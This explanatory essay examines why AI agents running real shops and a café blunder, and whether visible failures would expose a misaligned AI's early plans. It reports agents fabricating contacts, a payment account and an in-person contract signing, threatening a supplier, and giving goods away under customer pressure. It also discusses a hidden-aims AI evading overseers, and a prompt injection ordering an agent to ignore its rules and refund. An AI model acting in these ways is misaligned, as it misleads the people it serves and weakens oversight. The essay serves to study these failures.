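# Why AI agents blunder: missing knowledge, trained agreeableness, memory limits or weak reasoning

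## What AI agents get wrong, and why some people find it reassuring

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop and uses tools to act. It can send an email, change a price or place an order, then use the result to decide what to do next. Since 2025 a few companies have let agents run small businesses with real customers and money. The best-known trial is a shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude ran the shop for about a month in the spring of 2025, lost money, and made mistakes that a human shopkeeper wouldn't make.

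Some people find such mistakes reassuring. They reason that if an AI this clever cannot sell soft drinks at a profit, an AI that turned against its makers would also fail in its first attempts, and everyone would see it happen. Whether that follows depends on why the agents blunder. The main possible causes are missing knowledge, a trained tendency to please people, limited memory, and weak reasoning over long tasks.

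### The shop and its successors

Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Andon Labs had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which language models run a vending machine business, and the two companies wanted to see how the results carried over to a real shop. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets stacked on top, and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop, and Anthropic's June 2025 report, *Project Vend*, calls the model "Claudius" to distinguish it from Claude in its ordinary uses.

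Anthropic told Claudius in writing that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius had a starting balance and a rough idea of how much the machine could hold. "Kind humans" at Andon Labs would restock the shelves for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Claudius could search the web, use email, keep notes, change the checkout prices, and talk with customers on Slack, the workplace chat program. It decided what to stock, when to reorder and how to answer people, and it could sell things other than snacks.

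Parts of this set-up were staged. The email tool sent no real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The customers were also unusual, because they were Anthropic employees who started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it.

It did some of the job well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. It took up a suggestion to sell special items by pre-order, and it refused to give instructions for making harmful substances. But Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, for reasons that included these:

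- It passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.
- For a time it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.
- It quoted prices for metal cubes, a novelty that had caught on in the office, without any research, and sold them below cost.
- It raised a price in response to demand only once, on a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95.
- It kept selling Coke Zero at $3.00 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out.
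- It handed out discount codes to people who pressed for them, and let many others bring down prices it had already quoted.
- It gave away goods for nothing, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.
- It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers.
- It announced an end to discount codes and was offering them again within days.
- It reported a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist, and threatened to find another supplier of the service when a real employee said so.
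- It claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons.
- It promised to deliver goods in person, in a blue blazer and a red tie, and then tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security team.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published in December under the same title, describes a more successful business. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, ran it with more tools, revised instructions and an AI chief executive. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and the business had branches in New York and London. The agents still needed people to get them out of trouble with customers.

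Other vending machine agents have blundered as well as Claudius. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, where Andon Labs had tried six models. The machines had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods in total, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs staff. One agent offered a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 during a "Happy Hour" when everything was that price. Another drafted an email to MIT about licensing the university's language-processing algorithms, because a customer had claimed to have a million dollars to spend on some. A human reviewer stopped the email.

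In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a café in Stockholm, where human baristas make the coffee and an agent called Mona is in charge (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*). Some of the management was competent. According to Fortune (2026), the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the résumés, held the phone interviews and made the offers by itself. The purchasing was poor. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the "Hall of Shame".

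The Stockholm café run by the AI agent Mona was still not making a profit in November. It had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Luna, the agent that manages an Andon Labs store in San Francisco, forgot a policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

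These stories are a poor guide to how often agents fail. Andon Labs puts agents into such situations to expose their weaknesses, and somebody tried to trick the agent several times a day at most of its office machines. Andon Labs concedes that this may make the tests somewhat less realistic. But the stories do show a wide range of failures, in enough detail to ask what caused each one.

### From text predictor to shopkeeper

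Claude, which ran the shop, began as a text predictor. Developers take an enormous amount of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, a great many facts and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these improve its predictions.

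A model learns general facts from its training text, which will contain plenty about what soft drinks cost and how shops make money, but not what a particular wholesaler charged last Tuesday.

A model trained only to predict text is hard to talk to. If asked a question, it may respond with five more, since lists of questions are common in its training text. So the developers train it again. They show it sample conversations in which an assistant answers well. Then they have it write several answers to the same request, and people, or another model with written guidelines, judge which answer is better. The developers train a scoring model to predict those judgements, then use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to shift the original model towards answers that score highly. Judges tend to favour answers that are useful, polite and harmless, so the resulting assistant is strongly inclined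 to do what the user asks. Developers also reward models for success at tasks with checkable results, such as programming. Claudius, however, was not trained to run a shop. Anthropic used its general assistant in both phases.

Turning an assistant into an agent mostly takes ordinary software. A program sends the model text containing its instructions, a description of its tools and the latest messages, and the model writes a reply. If the reply includes a tool call, such as a web search for Irn-Bru, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model's weights don't change between calls, so an agent like Claudius can learn from Monday's mistake only if the text it receives on Tuesday contains some trace of it.

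Engineers call everything they build around the model its scaffolding: the instructions, tools, note stores, and any procedure the agent has to follow before it acts. Better scaffolding can change an agent's behaviour a good deal without any change to the model. Anthropic thought it very likely that many of Claudius's mistakes came from too little scaffolding.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one moment, and its length is limited. A month of orders, prices and Slack messages would have overflowed Claudius's window, so it needed a place to keep notes. The agent loses whatever falls outside the window unless it saved the information and fetches it again. When Claudius set a price, it could therefore draw only on what it had learned in training and what was in the window at the time.

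### The visible-failure argument

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The worry about such systems is that one of them might quietly gather money, computing power or influence until people could no longer stop it. The shopkeepers suggest a reply to that worry, the visible-failure argument, which has five premises:

1. Capable AI agents still blunder when they act in the real world.
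2. They blunder because they lack situational knowledge, and intelligence cannot replace it.
3. A misaligned AI would lack this knowledge too.
4. So its early plans would fail.
5. People would see the failures and act on them in time.

Situational knowledge means facts about the particular place, people and moment in which an agent acts, such as that a kitchen has no stove or a fridge has free cola in it. The idea that intelligence can't replace such facts is familiar from debates that have little to do with rogue machines. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, an essay about economic growth, argues that intelligent people tend to overrate the importance of intelligence, and cites Silicon Valley as an example. Its evidence is that companies that make physical goods find it much harder to scale up than software companies.

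The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* uses a human schemer as its example, Vladimir Putin, who planned the invasion of Ukraine largely alone and in secret and sidelined his policy and military advisers. To succeed, he needed information from the ground about how Ukrainians would respond, including who would collaborate and who would fight, which a mastermind working in isolation does not have.

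The example also supports the third premise, because secrecy makes the shortage of information worse. Claudius could freely ask Andon Labs questions, but an AI hiding its aims could hardly ask its overseers which of its messages they read.

A shortage of facts makes plans fail mostly because the chances of error accumulate. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which depends on a different local fact, and the planner gets each fact right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them is enough to make the plan fail, it works about 35% of the time (0.9^10). The word "early" in the fourth premise also matters. Where many AI systems exist, the first to make a move will tend to be one that badly overrates its chances, so the first attempts should be among the worst.

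The last premise makes the failures reassuring. A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to the danger. Many early writers on AI risk expected no warning shots. *Preparing for a warning shot* associates that view with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and summarises it roughly as the belief that once the evidence arrives, it is already too late. The essay considers this assumption weaker now, because AI abilities have proved jagged, strong at one task and weak at the next, and because progress towards very powerful AI may be slow or may fizzle out. Either would make a clumsy attempt at harm possible before a competent one.

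An attempt of this kind still has to get people's attention. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists four criteria for a candidate event. It should be plausible given what is now known, early enough for an effective response, visceral enough to make an impression, and sudden enough that society experiences it as a distinct moment. People may not notice gradual harm or grasp what it implies. The fifth premise assumes that at least some of a misaligned AI's early failures would meet these criteria.

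Everything from the third premise onwards depends on the diagnosis in the second, which the blunders alone do not establish. For example, two AI shopkeepers could each sell a tungsten cube for $50 that cost the shop $80, and their accounts would show the same $30 loss. One might never have learned the wholesale price, while the other had the invoice in its context window but let a customer talk it down because it could not say no.

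The reassuring argument depends on failures like the first shopkeeper's, which should recur wherever an AI acts without the local facts, as it often would in carrying out a secret plan. The second shopkeeper knew what the cube cost. Its record gives good reason to expect more losses whenever a customer pleads for a discount, but an AI working against people's wishes might not have the same weakness for granting them. The second shopkeeper's losses therefore give little reason to predict that a hostile plan would fail for lack of knowledge.

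Either missing knowledge or trained agreeableness could explain Claudius's mistakes with the real cubes. It quoted prices without researching them, which looks like missing knowledge, but Anthropic also speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. Anthropic says it worked on both problems in the second phase, making the purchase price of every item visible to the agent at all times and improving the instructions to curb unwise discounts. The model changed as well. Sales at a loss became rarer, but with so many changes at once, it is impossible to tell which ones helped. Finding out would require running the same sale again with only one thing changed.

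## Four causes of failure and the tests that tell them apart

A one-change test reruns a task with one suspected cause removed and everything else as it was, to see whether the failure goes away. Here is an invented case to try it on. An agent runs an online lamp shop, and the owner has told it to ship only to customers' current addresses. Ms Okafor orders a lamp. The agent sends it to her old flat at 14 Mill Lane, though she now lives at 9 Harbour Road. This could have happened in at least four ways:

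- Nobody told the shop that she had moved.
- The agent had her new address, but her former flatmate begged it to send the lamp to Mill Lane and promised to pass it on.
- She wrote to the agent about the move three weeks earlier. Her message has since dropped out of the context window, and the agent kept no note of it.
- Both addresses were in the window, along with the date of the move, and the agent picked the wrong one.

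The label on the parcel looks the same every time.

### The causes and their tests

If nobody mentioned the move, the agent has a knowledge gap, meaning it needs a fact that it neither learned in training nor has in its input. The test is to add one line giving the new address, after which the lamp should go to Harbour Road. The result is harder to interpret when the model might already have known the fact. Models can sometimes state a fact when asked directly but fail to use it when they act, which is called unused knowledge. In that case, the added line is only a reminder. This isn't a concern with Ms Okafor's address, which no model learns in training, but a model may well have learned what happens to an egg in a high-speed oven. For general facts like that, the experimenter should first ask the model in a separate conversation.

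The flatmate succeeded because of the agent's agreeableness, a trained tendency to grant requests, accept what people say and avoid refusing them, even against the assigned goal. To test for it, the experimenter changes the agent's role, its incentive or the person making the request, but keeps the facts the same. For example, the agent could review the flatmate's request as an auditor of somebody else's shop. If it then says that the lamp should go to Harbour Road, it probably had what it needed to give that answer as the shopkeeper. The change must not affect who is entitled to what. Putting the request in Ms Okafor's name would alter the facts as well as the pressure, because she has more right than her flatmate to redirect her own parcel.

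*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a strict version of this test, in which the model receives exactly the same words under a different sender's name. The paper cites an experiment that presented wrong claims in maths and logic problems either as the model's own thoughts or as text from a user, a tool or a memory store. Changing only the label raised the rate at which models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

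In a memory failure, the agent once had the fact but cannot use it when it decides, because the fact is gone or the agent did not fetch it. The test is to restore the fact, here by putting Ms Okafor's message back in the context window as she wrote it. This is nearly the same edit as supplying a missing fact, and either one should get the lamp to the right house. To tell a memory failure from a knowledge gap, someone therefore has to check the earlier inputs to see whether the agent ever had the address.

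It also matters that only one message is restored, not many old notes, because extra memory can do harm. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts without a memory system. An AI judge traced 52% of the failures to a remembered item that the agent had followed, most often because the item was wrong.

The last cause is long-task reasoning failure. The agent has the needed facts in view and is pursuing the assigned goal, but it draws the wrong conclusion, fails to act on the right one, or cannot recover from an error. The test keeps the facts and goal fixed and adds either more room to reason, a checklist, or a stronger model. The checklist might make the agent compare the date of the move with the date of the order before it prints a label. It must not make the agent ask Ms Okafor where she lives, because her answer would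 be a new fact. Using a stronger model isolates reasoning least well, since that model will also know more and may differ in its trained agreeableness.

*MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, counts a failure as one of reasoning rather than memory if the agent has already retrieved the fact it must use. In one case, the model had a note that a man called Marek gives his carved wooden coin only to friends of at least seven years. The friend in the question qualified, and the model quoted the note but still hedged its answer.

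*Know It, Act on It* (2026) used a two-step test to find the cause of failure in 722 cases where an agent could state a user's preference when asked but didn't act on it. The researchers first gave the agent the passage of conversation that contained the preference. If it then acted correctly, the memory system had failed to fetch the passage. If it still failed, they stated the preference outright. An agent that then succeeded had been unable to extract the preference from the passage, while one that failed again couldn't apply even a plainly stated preference.

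If each history has only one cause, the tests for the lamp should come out roughly as follows. The cells show where the agent sends the lamp or recommends sending it.

| Change in the rerun | Nobody mentioned the move | The flatmate begged | The message was lost | The agent mixed up the addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the new address | Harbour Road | Mill Lane | Harbour Road | Either |
| Make the agent an auditor | Mill Lane | Harbour Road | Mill Lane | Mill Lane |
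| Restore the old message | No message exists | Mill Lane | Harbour Road | Mill Lane |
| Allow more reasoning, with no new facts | Mill Lane | Either | Mill Lane | Harbour Road |

Real failures often have several causes at once, and the results are then less tidy.

### Why the agent's account and the look of the mistake are not enough

An agent's explanation of its own mistake is not fully reliable, though asking for one takes much less work than running tests. The explanation is more text from the same model, written afterwards from whatever is in the context window. If Ms Okafor's message has dropped out of the window, the agent has no trace of having forgotten it. A model that tends to accept what people say may also accept whatever cause the questioner suggests. People cannot always explain their own actions either. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen noted in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*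 (1983) that a person exercising a practised skill cannot describe how they control it or what information they rely on.

How bad a mistake looks is also a poor guide to its cause. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, warns of a "false symmetry" between an error's causes and its effects. Fatal accidents often come from ordinary absent-minded slips, though managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume a monumental blunder. Somebody who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster is only mildly embarrassed, but a wrongly operated control contributed to the disaster at Chernobyl. Similarly, an AI agent might make an absurd purchase because it lost a single note, rather than because it is deeply ignorant of the world.

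Hindsight is another source of bias. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a National Academies Press chapter on medical accidents, describes how knowing the outcome leads reviewers to pick out a single cause and overlook the others.

Researchers have tried to do better by having AI models read the complete log of a failed run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for doing this on 300 text logs. Its own method was the most accurate, and found the exact step of the decisive error in 76 to 80% of cases, depending on which model read the logs. But the argument about misaligned AI depends on the kind of error, which the method named correctly in only 34 to 41% of cases.

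Longer logs are even harder to diagnose. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges tend to settle early on a plausible diagnosis and leave much of a long log unread. Pressing Claude Opus 4.8 to look for evidence it hadn't examined raised its score on 50 long records from 0.471 to 0.608, where 1 is perfect. On short logs, where the judges had already read nearly everything, the same pressure lowered their scores, with GPT-5.5 falling from 0.516 to 0.437 on one benchmark. The paper also points out that outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning of many commercial models, which may contain the decisive error.

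Even a correct label may only mark something that accompanied the failure rather than caused it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from a collection of attacks on agents. The harmful text reached the agent in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the test's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. The first figure therefore doesn't show that online services are the weak point.

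### Running the tests properly

An agent's behavior varies randomly between runs, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose the lamp agent wrongly sends the parcel to Mill Lane 40% of the time. A rerun with a change that has no effect will still come out right 60% of the time, making the change look like a fix. Ten correct reruns in a row would happen by luck only about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore reruns each step many times, with and without a change, and compares the distributions of outcomes.

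The experimenter also has to start the rerun before the decision that leads to the failure. In Shah's example, a customer service agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, pays, and writes a polite confirmation. The payment does the damage, but it follows automatically from the decision one step earlier. In the lamp case, the rerun has to begin before the agent chooses an address. If it begins after the courier has left, the lamp will still end up at Mill Lane, even if the agent learns the right address.

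Finding the decisive step does not identify the cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if replacing it and rerunning everything that follows turns failure into success. This helps with repairs, but replacing "Mill Lane" with "Harbour Road" at the moment of choice would prevent the lamp error in all four histories. To tell the histories apart, a test has to change the suspected cause.

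Two controls help. The first adds a placebo, a useless line of about the same length, to show whether any interruption would have helped the agent. The second reverses the test by deleting Ms Okafor's message from a run in which the lamp arrived safely, to see whether the lamp now goes astray.

Restarting a run with everything else unchanged is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from simulated runs, using a fixed program in place of a language model, and restarted from the saved copies. The restarts differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the program's place in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the restarts only with each other would not have revealed the problem,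 because restarts from the same copy always agreed.

It is harder to rerun a conversation with a customer than to rerun a program. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies and then replays the user's later messages exactly as recorded. This keeps the user's side of the conversation fixed, but the user may then be responding to something the model no longer said.

### "Cannot" and "does not"

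A successful rerun can show that an agent was able to get the task right, which is half of a criterion that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2021. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, a language model for writing computer programs. An appendix sets out when they would call such a model misaligned. It has to produce one output where the user would prefer another, and it has to be capable of two things:

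- producing the output that the user prefers
- distinguishing situations where the user wants that output from situations where the user wants the other.

"Capable" includes latent abilities. A model counts as capable of a task if better prompts, a little further training or direct changes to its internals can draw out an existing ability to do it. A model also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the same ability.

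Chen and colleagues applied the criterion to bugs. They gave Codex 158 short programming exercises, each preceded by three correct solutions to other exercises, three solutions with subtle bugs, or no examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Its results after correct examples showed that it was capable of writing better code. They assumed that it could also tell what the user wanted, because a little training would teach it to detect the instruction. They concluded that Codex was misaligned, meaning that it was closer to "trying" to continue with similar text than to help.

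The criterion separates two of the lamp histories. If nobody mentioned the move, the agent cannot choose Harbour Road, because no prompt can draw out an address the model has never received. Supplying the address would give it new information. The agent that gave in to the flatmate already had the address and, if the auditor test succeeds, could tell what the owner wanted. It could have refused but didn't. Chen and colleagues cared about this difference because they were looking for problems that greater ability would not solve, and the larger versions of Codex were more affected by the buggy examples.

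The other two cases are harder to classify. After a memory failure, the model would do the right thing if it could see the message, but the agent as a whole can't because it has no note to consult. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whether the model or the agent is being judged. Reasoning failures are hard to classify because "capable" covers so much. If a checklist gets the lamp to Harbour Road, the agent had the ability all along, so it may count as misaligned even if it only confused two addresses. That is a much weaker charge than pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend.

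It can also be hard to establish that a model had an ability in the first place. Strange input may confuse a model so badly that it can't do well in that situation, however well it does elsewhere. Chen and colleagues considered this unlikely for Codex, since its training code contained plenty of ordinary bugs. Getting a model to show an ability on request provides suggestive but limited evidence. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) explicitly prompted three models for a type of non-causal content and got it in 80 to 87% of trials, but still cautions against treating such requests as a general measure of capability.

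In a shop, the owner and the customer want different things, so applying the criterion requires deciding whose preference counts. This difficulty did not arise with Codex. Chen and colleagues concede in a footnote that their definition has "various problems and subtleties".

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists and engineers were classifying human errors long before AI agents made any. James Reason's classification starts from what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is fine but the person carries it out wrongly, as when a doctor means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. In a lapse, memory fails, as when a nurse forgets a dose and gives it late. In a mistake, the person does what they planned, but the plan is wrong.

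A lapse is close to a memory failure in an agent. Reason divides memory failures by stage, and each stage has a rough counterpart in agents: the agent never saved the fact, the saved note got lost or garbled, or the agent didn't fetch it in time. An agent would make a slip if it concluded "Harbour Road" and then printed "Mill Lane". *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a classification of agent failures, has a category for actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning. This section counts them as reasoning failures because the agent did not act on the right conclusion.

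Reason also gives an example of unused knowledge. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, and six people died. He normally drove the route in a single-decker. He told the inquest that it was not in his mind that he was driving a double-decker, though he would surely have answered correctly if someone had asked him which type of bus it was.

Rasmussen sorted behaviour by how people control it. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure for a familiar situation. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits an unfamiliar situation, and people have to state their goal, think up plans and work out what each would do. He illustrates how hard it is to shift from rule-based to knowledge-based behaviour with testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant that had a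 serious accident in 1979. They were still trying to work out which procedure to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

Reason combined the two schemes. His "knowledge-based mistakes" are errors made while reasoning through a new problem, and somebody can make one despite having every relevant fact. An agent that did so would have a reasoning failure, and supplying more facts would not fix it. The name is confusing because it can suggest a missing fact, and Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors*, a teaching page on patient safety, does define these mistakes as the result of "knowledge deficits". Reason's own medical example is also very nearly a knowledge gap, as a junior doctor fails to reduce a drug dose because he or she doesn't appreciate that patients with kidney disease need less.

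Agreeableness does not fit any of these categories well. The agent that gave in to the flatmate carried out its plan, forgot nothing and may have understood the situation perfectly. Reason has a separate category, violations, for people who depart from a rule they ought to follow. An employee who sent the lamp to Mill Lane as a favour would probably belong there.

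## Missing knowledge, and knowledge the agent had but did not use

When an agent makes an ignorant-looking mistake, people tend to say that it didn't know something. Leaving aside facts that the agent once had and then lost, this can mean four things:

- The model never learned a general fact in training.
- The fact is local, such as what is in the staff fridge, and nobody has put it into the agent's input.
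- The agent could have looked the fact up and didn't.
- The fact is unused knowledge, which the model can state when asked but doesn't think of when it acts.

An agent has a knowledge gap when it never learned a fact or is missing a local one. A case where the agent skips a look-up is harder to classify, because it lacks the fact but has a way to get it.

### The onion contract

Anthropic reports that in the second phase of Project Vend, a product engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius's AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, called the price lock "Brilliant!" and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions in January, and the shop would then pay the engineer the difference if the market price was above $0.65, or the engineer would pay the shop if it was below. Neither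 agent saw a problem until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958. Seymour Cash then cancelled the plan and apologised for the "initial overreach".

The mistake went away after the employee added one fact, which fits missing knowledge and unused knowledge equally well. The employee's message may have told the model about a law it didn't know, or only reminded it of one it had learned in training.

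Anthropic's account doesn't mention any check of whether the agents' model already knew about the ban. Asking the same model in a separate conversation whether US law bans futures trading in any farm product would test this. That is a fairer question than "What does the Onion Futures Act ban?", which gives away most of the answer. If the model reliably names onions, the agents had the knowledge and didn't use it.

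The Onion Futures Act is documented well enough for a model to have learned it. *Hold the Onions, Please!* (Grinder and Cooper, 2021) recounts how the Chicago Mercantile Exchange depended on egg and onion futures in the 1950s, until the Act banned onion futures from organised exchanges.

The employee may also have overstated the law. The U.S. Code forbids contracts for the future delivery of onions "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which roughly means an exchange. A private deal between an office shop and one customer may well fall outside that. Anthropic doesn't report that either agent checked. Perhaps they believed the second employee as readily as they had gone along with the first. This could be tested by telling the agents about an invented ban on cabbage contracts and seeing whether they cancel a cabbage deal too.

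### Separating ignorance from error

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small models a large set of general-knowledge questions, six times each. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right every time and as ignorant of it if it was never right, and they set aside the questions in between. They then asked the known questions again in altered settings. The mildest added an instruction to be factual and precise, and the harshest placed three wrongly answered questions before the real one. The models got 4 to 24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model and the setting. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron all six times, but called it a pentagon after the instruction to be factual.

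Simhi and colleagues also tried to correct the errors with a general plea for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text", without supplying any of the answers. This fixed 9 to 51% of the errors on questions the models knew, but only about 1 to 3% on questions they didn't. A reminder that contains no facts can therefore help distinguish missing knowledge from unused knowledge, while stating the fact cannot. In the onion case, someone could have switched off web search and asked the agents to look for legal problems before signing. An agent that then named the Act must have known about it, but one that didn't might still have known, since the plea left about half or more of the errors on known questions uncorrected.

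A model may have stored a fact that it can't produce when asked directly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked for the fact, either as a completion or as the answer to a question. To test recall, they took the article away and asked four questions, two in the order of the original text and two in reverse. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig and, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To count as recalling the fact, a model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time.

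GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34% when they had to answer at once, and 11 to 12% even when they could reason first. Missing knowledge was a much bigger problem for small models. The smallest, Gemma3 1B, failed to store 85% of the facts.

Obscurity affected recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Recall was also worse on reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When models could pick the answer from a list, they did no worse on reversed questions.

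An article about the onion law would typically start with the law and go on to onions, but an agent considering an onion contract has to make that connection in reverse, and the law is obscure. The agent therefore more likely failed to recall the law than never learned it. The evidence for this is indirect, because developers probably favour Wikipedia in training and Calderon and colleagues didn't test Claude. Their results also show that a model can fail to recall a stored fact when asked without context, so one failed answer doesn't prove ignorance.

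### Knowledge that does not come to mind during a task

Agents usually need a fact while working on something else, and they can overlook it even if they have learned it. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four assistants in the original post recommended walking, although they had very likely learned that the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

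Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 problems that hide an impossibility behind numbers and procedures, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, but avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. The researchers then asked four of the models again about the problems each had failed, this time without the distracting task. All four answered correctly more than 90% of the time, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the task had kept the models from using knowledge they had.

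That result is weaker than it sounds because Wu and colleagues repeated only the questions on which a model had noticed the problem in its first answer and gone ahead anyway, so it had already shown that it knew. The onion agents resemble the models that never raised the problem, which happened in 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, and the researchers didn't repeat those questions. They also chose problems that had made a model fail, so their figures don't show how often models fail this way in everyday use.

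A correct answer can also mislead. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may say "drive" because driving is usually the safe choice, without considering the car. They wrote 100 scenarios, each in two versions, and put a hidden obstacle in only one version. In one scenario, changing a couch to a lamp removed the obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly chose caution in practically every trial with the obstacle, but it also chose caution in 18% of trials without it. GPT-5.4 chose caution in 92% of trials with the obstacle and 31% without it, and human raters did so in about 96% and 10%.

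A cold check on the onion law therefore needs a control. The tester could offer the model the same deal in potatoes, which the law doesn't mention. A model that turns down both may just be wary of unusual contracts.

The same problem affects attempts to fix these lapses. Wu and colleagues raised models' scores substantially by telling them to check first whether the task was feasible. But every problem in their collection contained an impossibility, so a model that had only become more suspicious would also have scored better. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told four models to list the necessary conditions before answering, none became significantly better at distinguishing the two versions.

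*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible reason for such lapses while discussing how models reason about other people's beliefs. A model may use relevant knowledge only when the situation looks like a problem that calls for it. Seymour Cash received the onion contract as a purchasing request and researched suppliers. If this explanation is right, the same model might have found the legal problem had someone presented the deal as an exam question in commodities law.

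### Failing to look something up

Claudius's metal cubes are a different case, because no model could have learned in training what a supplier would charge for one that week. Claudius could have searched the web or emailed its wholesaler before it quoted a price, but it didn't. That could count as either a knowledge gap or a reasoning failure.

Missing knowledge could explain the loss, because Claudius had not learned the cost in training and did not have it in its input when it named a price. Telling it the cost might well have prevented the loss. Having a search tool doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the answer, and Anthropic thought better search tools would probably have helped. An agent also has little reason to check a guess if it doesn't realise how bad the guess is.

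Claudius arguably failed at reasoning, because it had enough information to realize that it should check the cost. It had been told to make a profit, it had a search tool, and nothing in its input gave the cost. Few employers would excuse a human shopkeeper for not knowing a cost they hadn't looked up. In the second phase, Anthropic made Claudius research a product before quoting a price, and counted such procedures among its most effective changes, even though the instruction itself contained no prices. But Claudius also had better research tools by then, and Anthropic says these helped a lot too.

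Both descriptions can apply to the same sale. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, split an agent's expected loss into two parts. Let V(a) be the value of action a, which depends on facts that the agent may be unsure of, and let E be the average over what the agent believes those facts might be. The two parts are:

- the loss from acting against its own beliefs: max E[V(a)] − E[V(chosen action)]
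- the value of the missing information: E[max V(a)] − max E[V(a)].

In an invented example, an agent selling cubes for a shop believes that each cube costs the shop either $40 or $80, with equal probability. It can quote $60, which every customer accepts, or $100, which one customer in four accepts. The table gives the average profit per customer.

| Quote | If the cube costs $40 | If the cube costs $80 | Average |
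|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $20 | −$20 | $0 |
| $100 | $15 | $5 | $10 |

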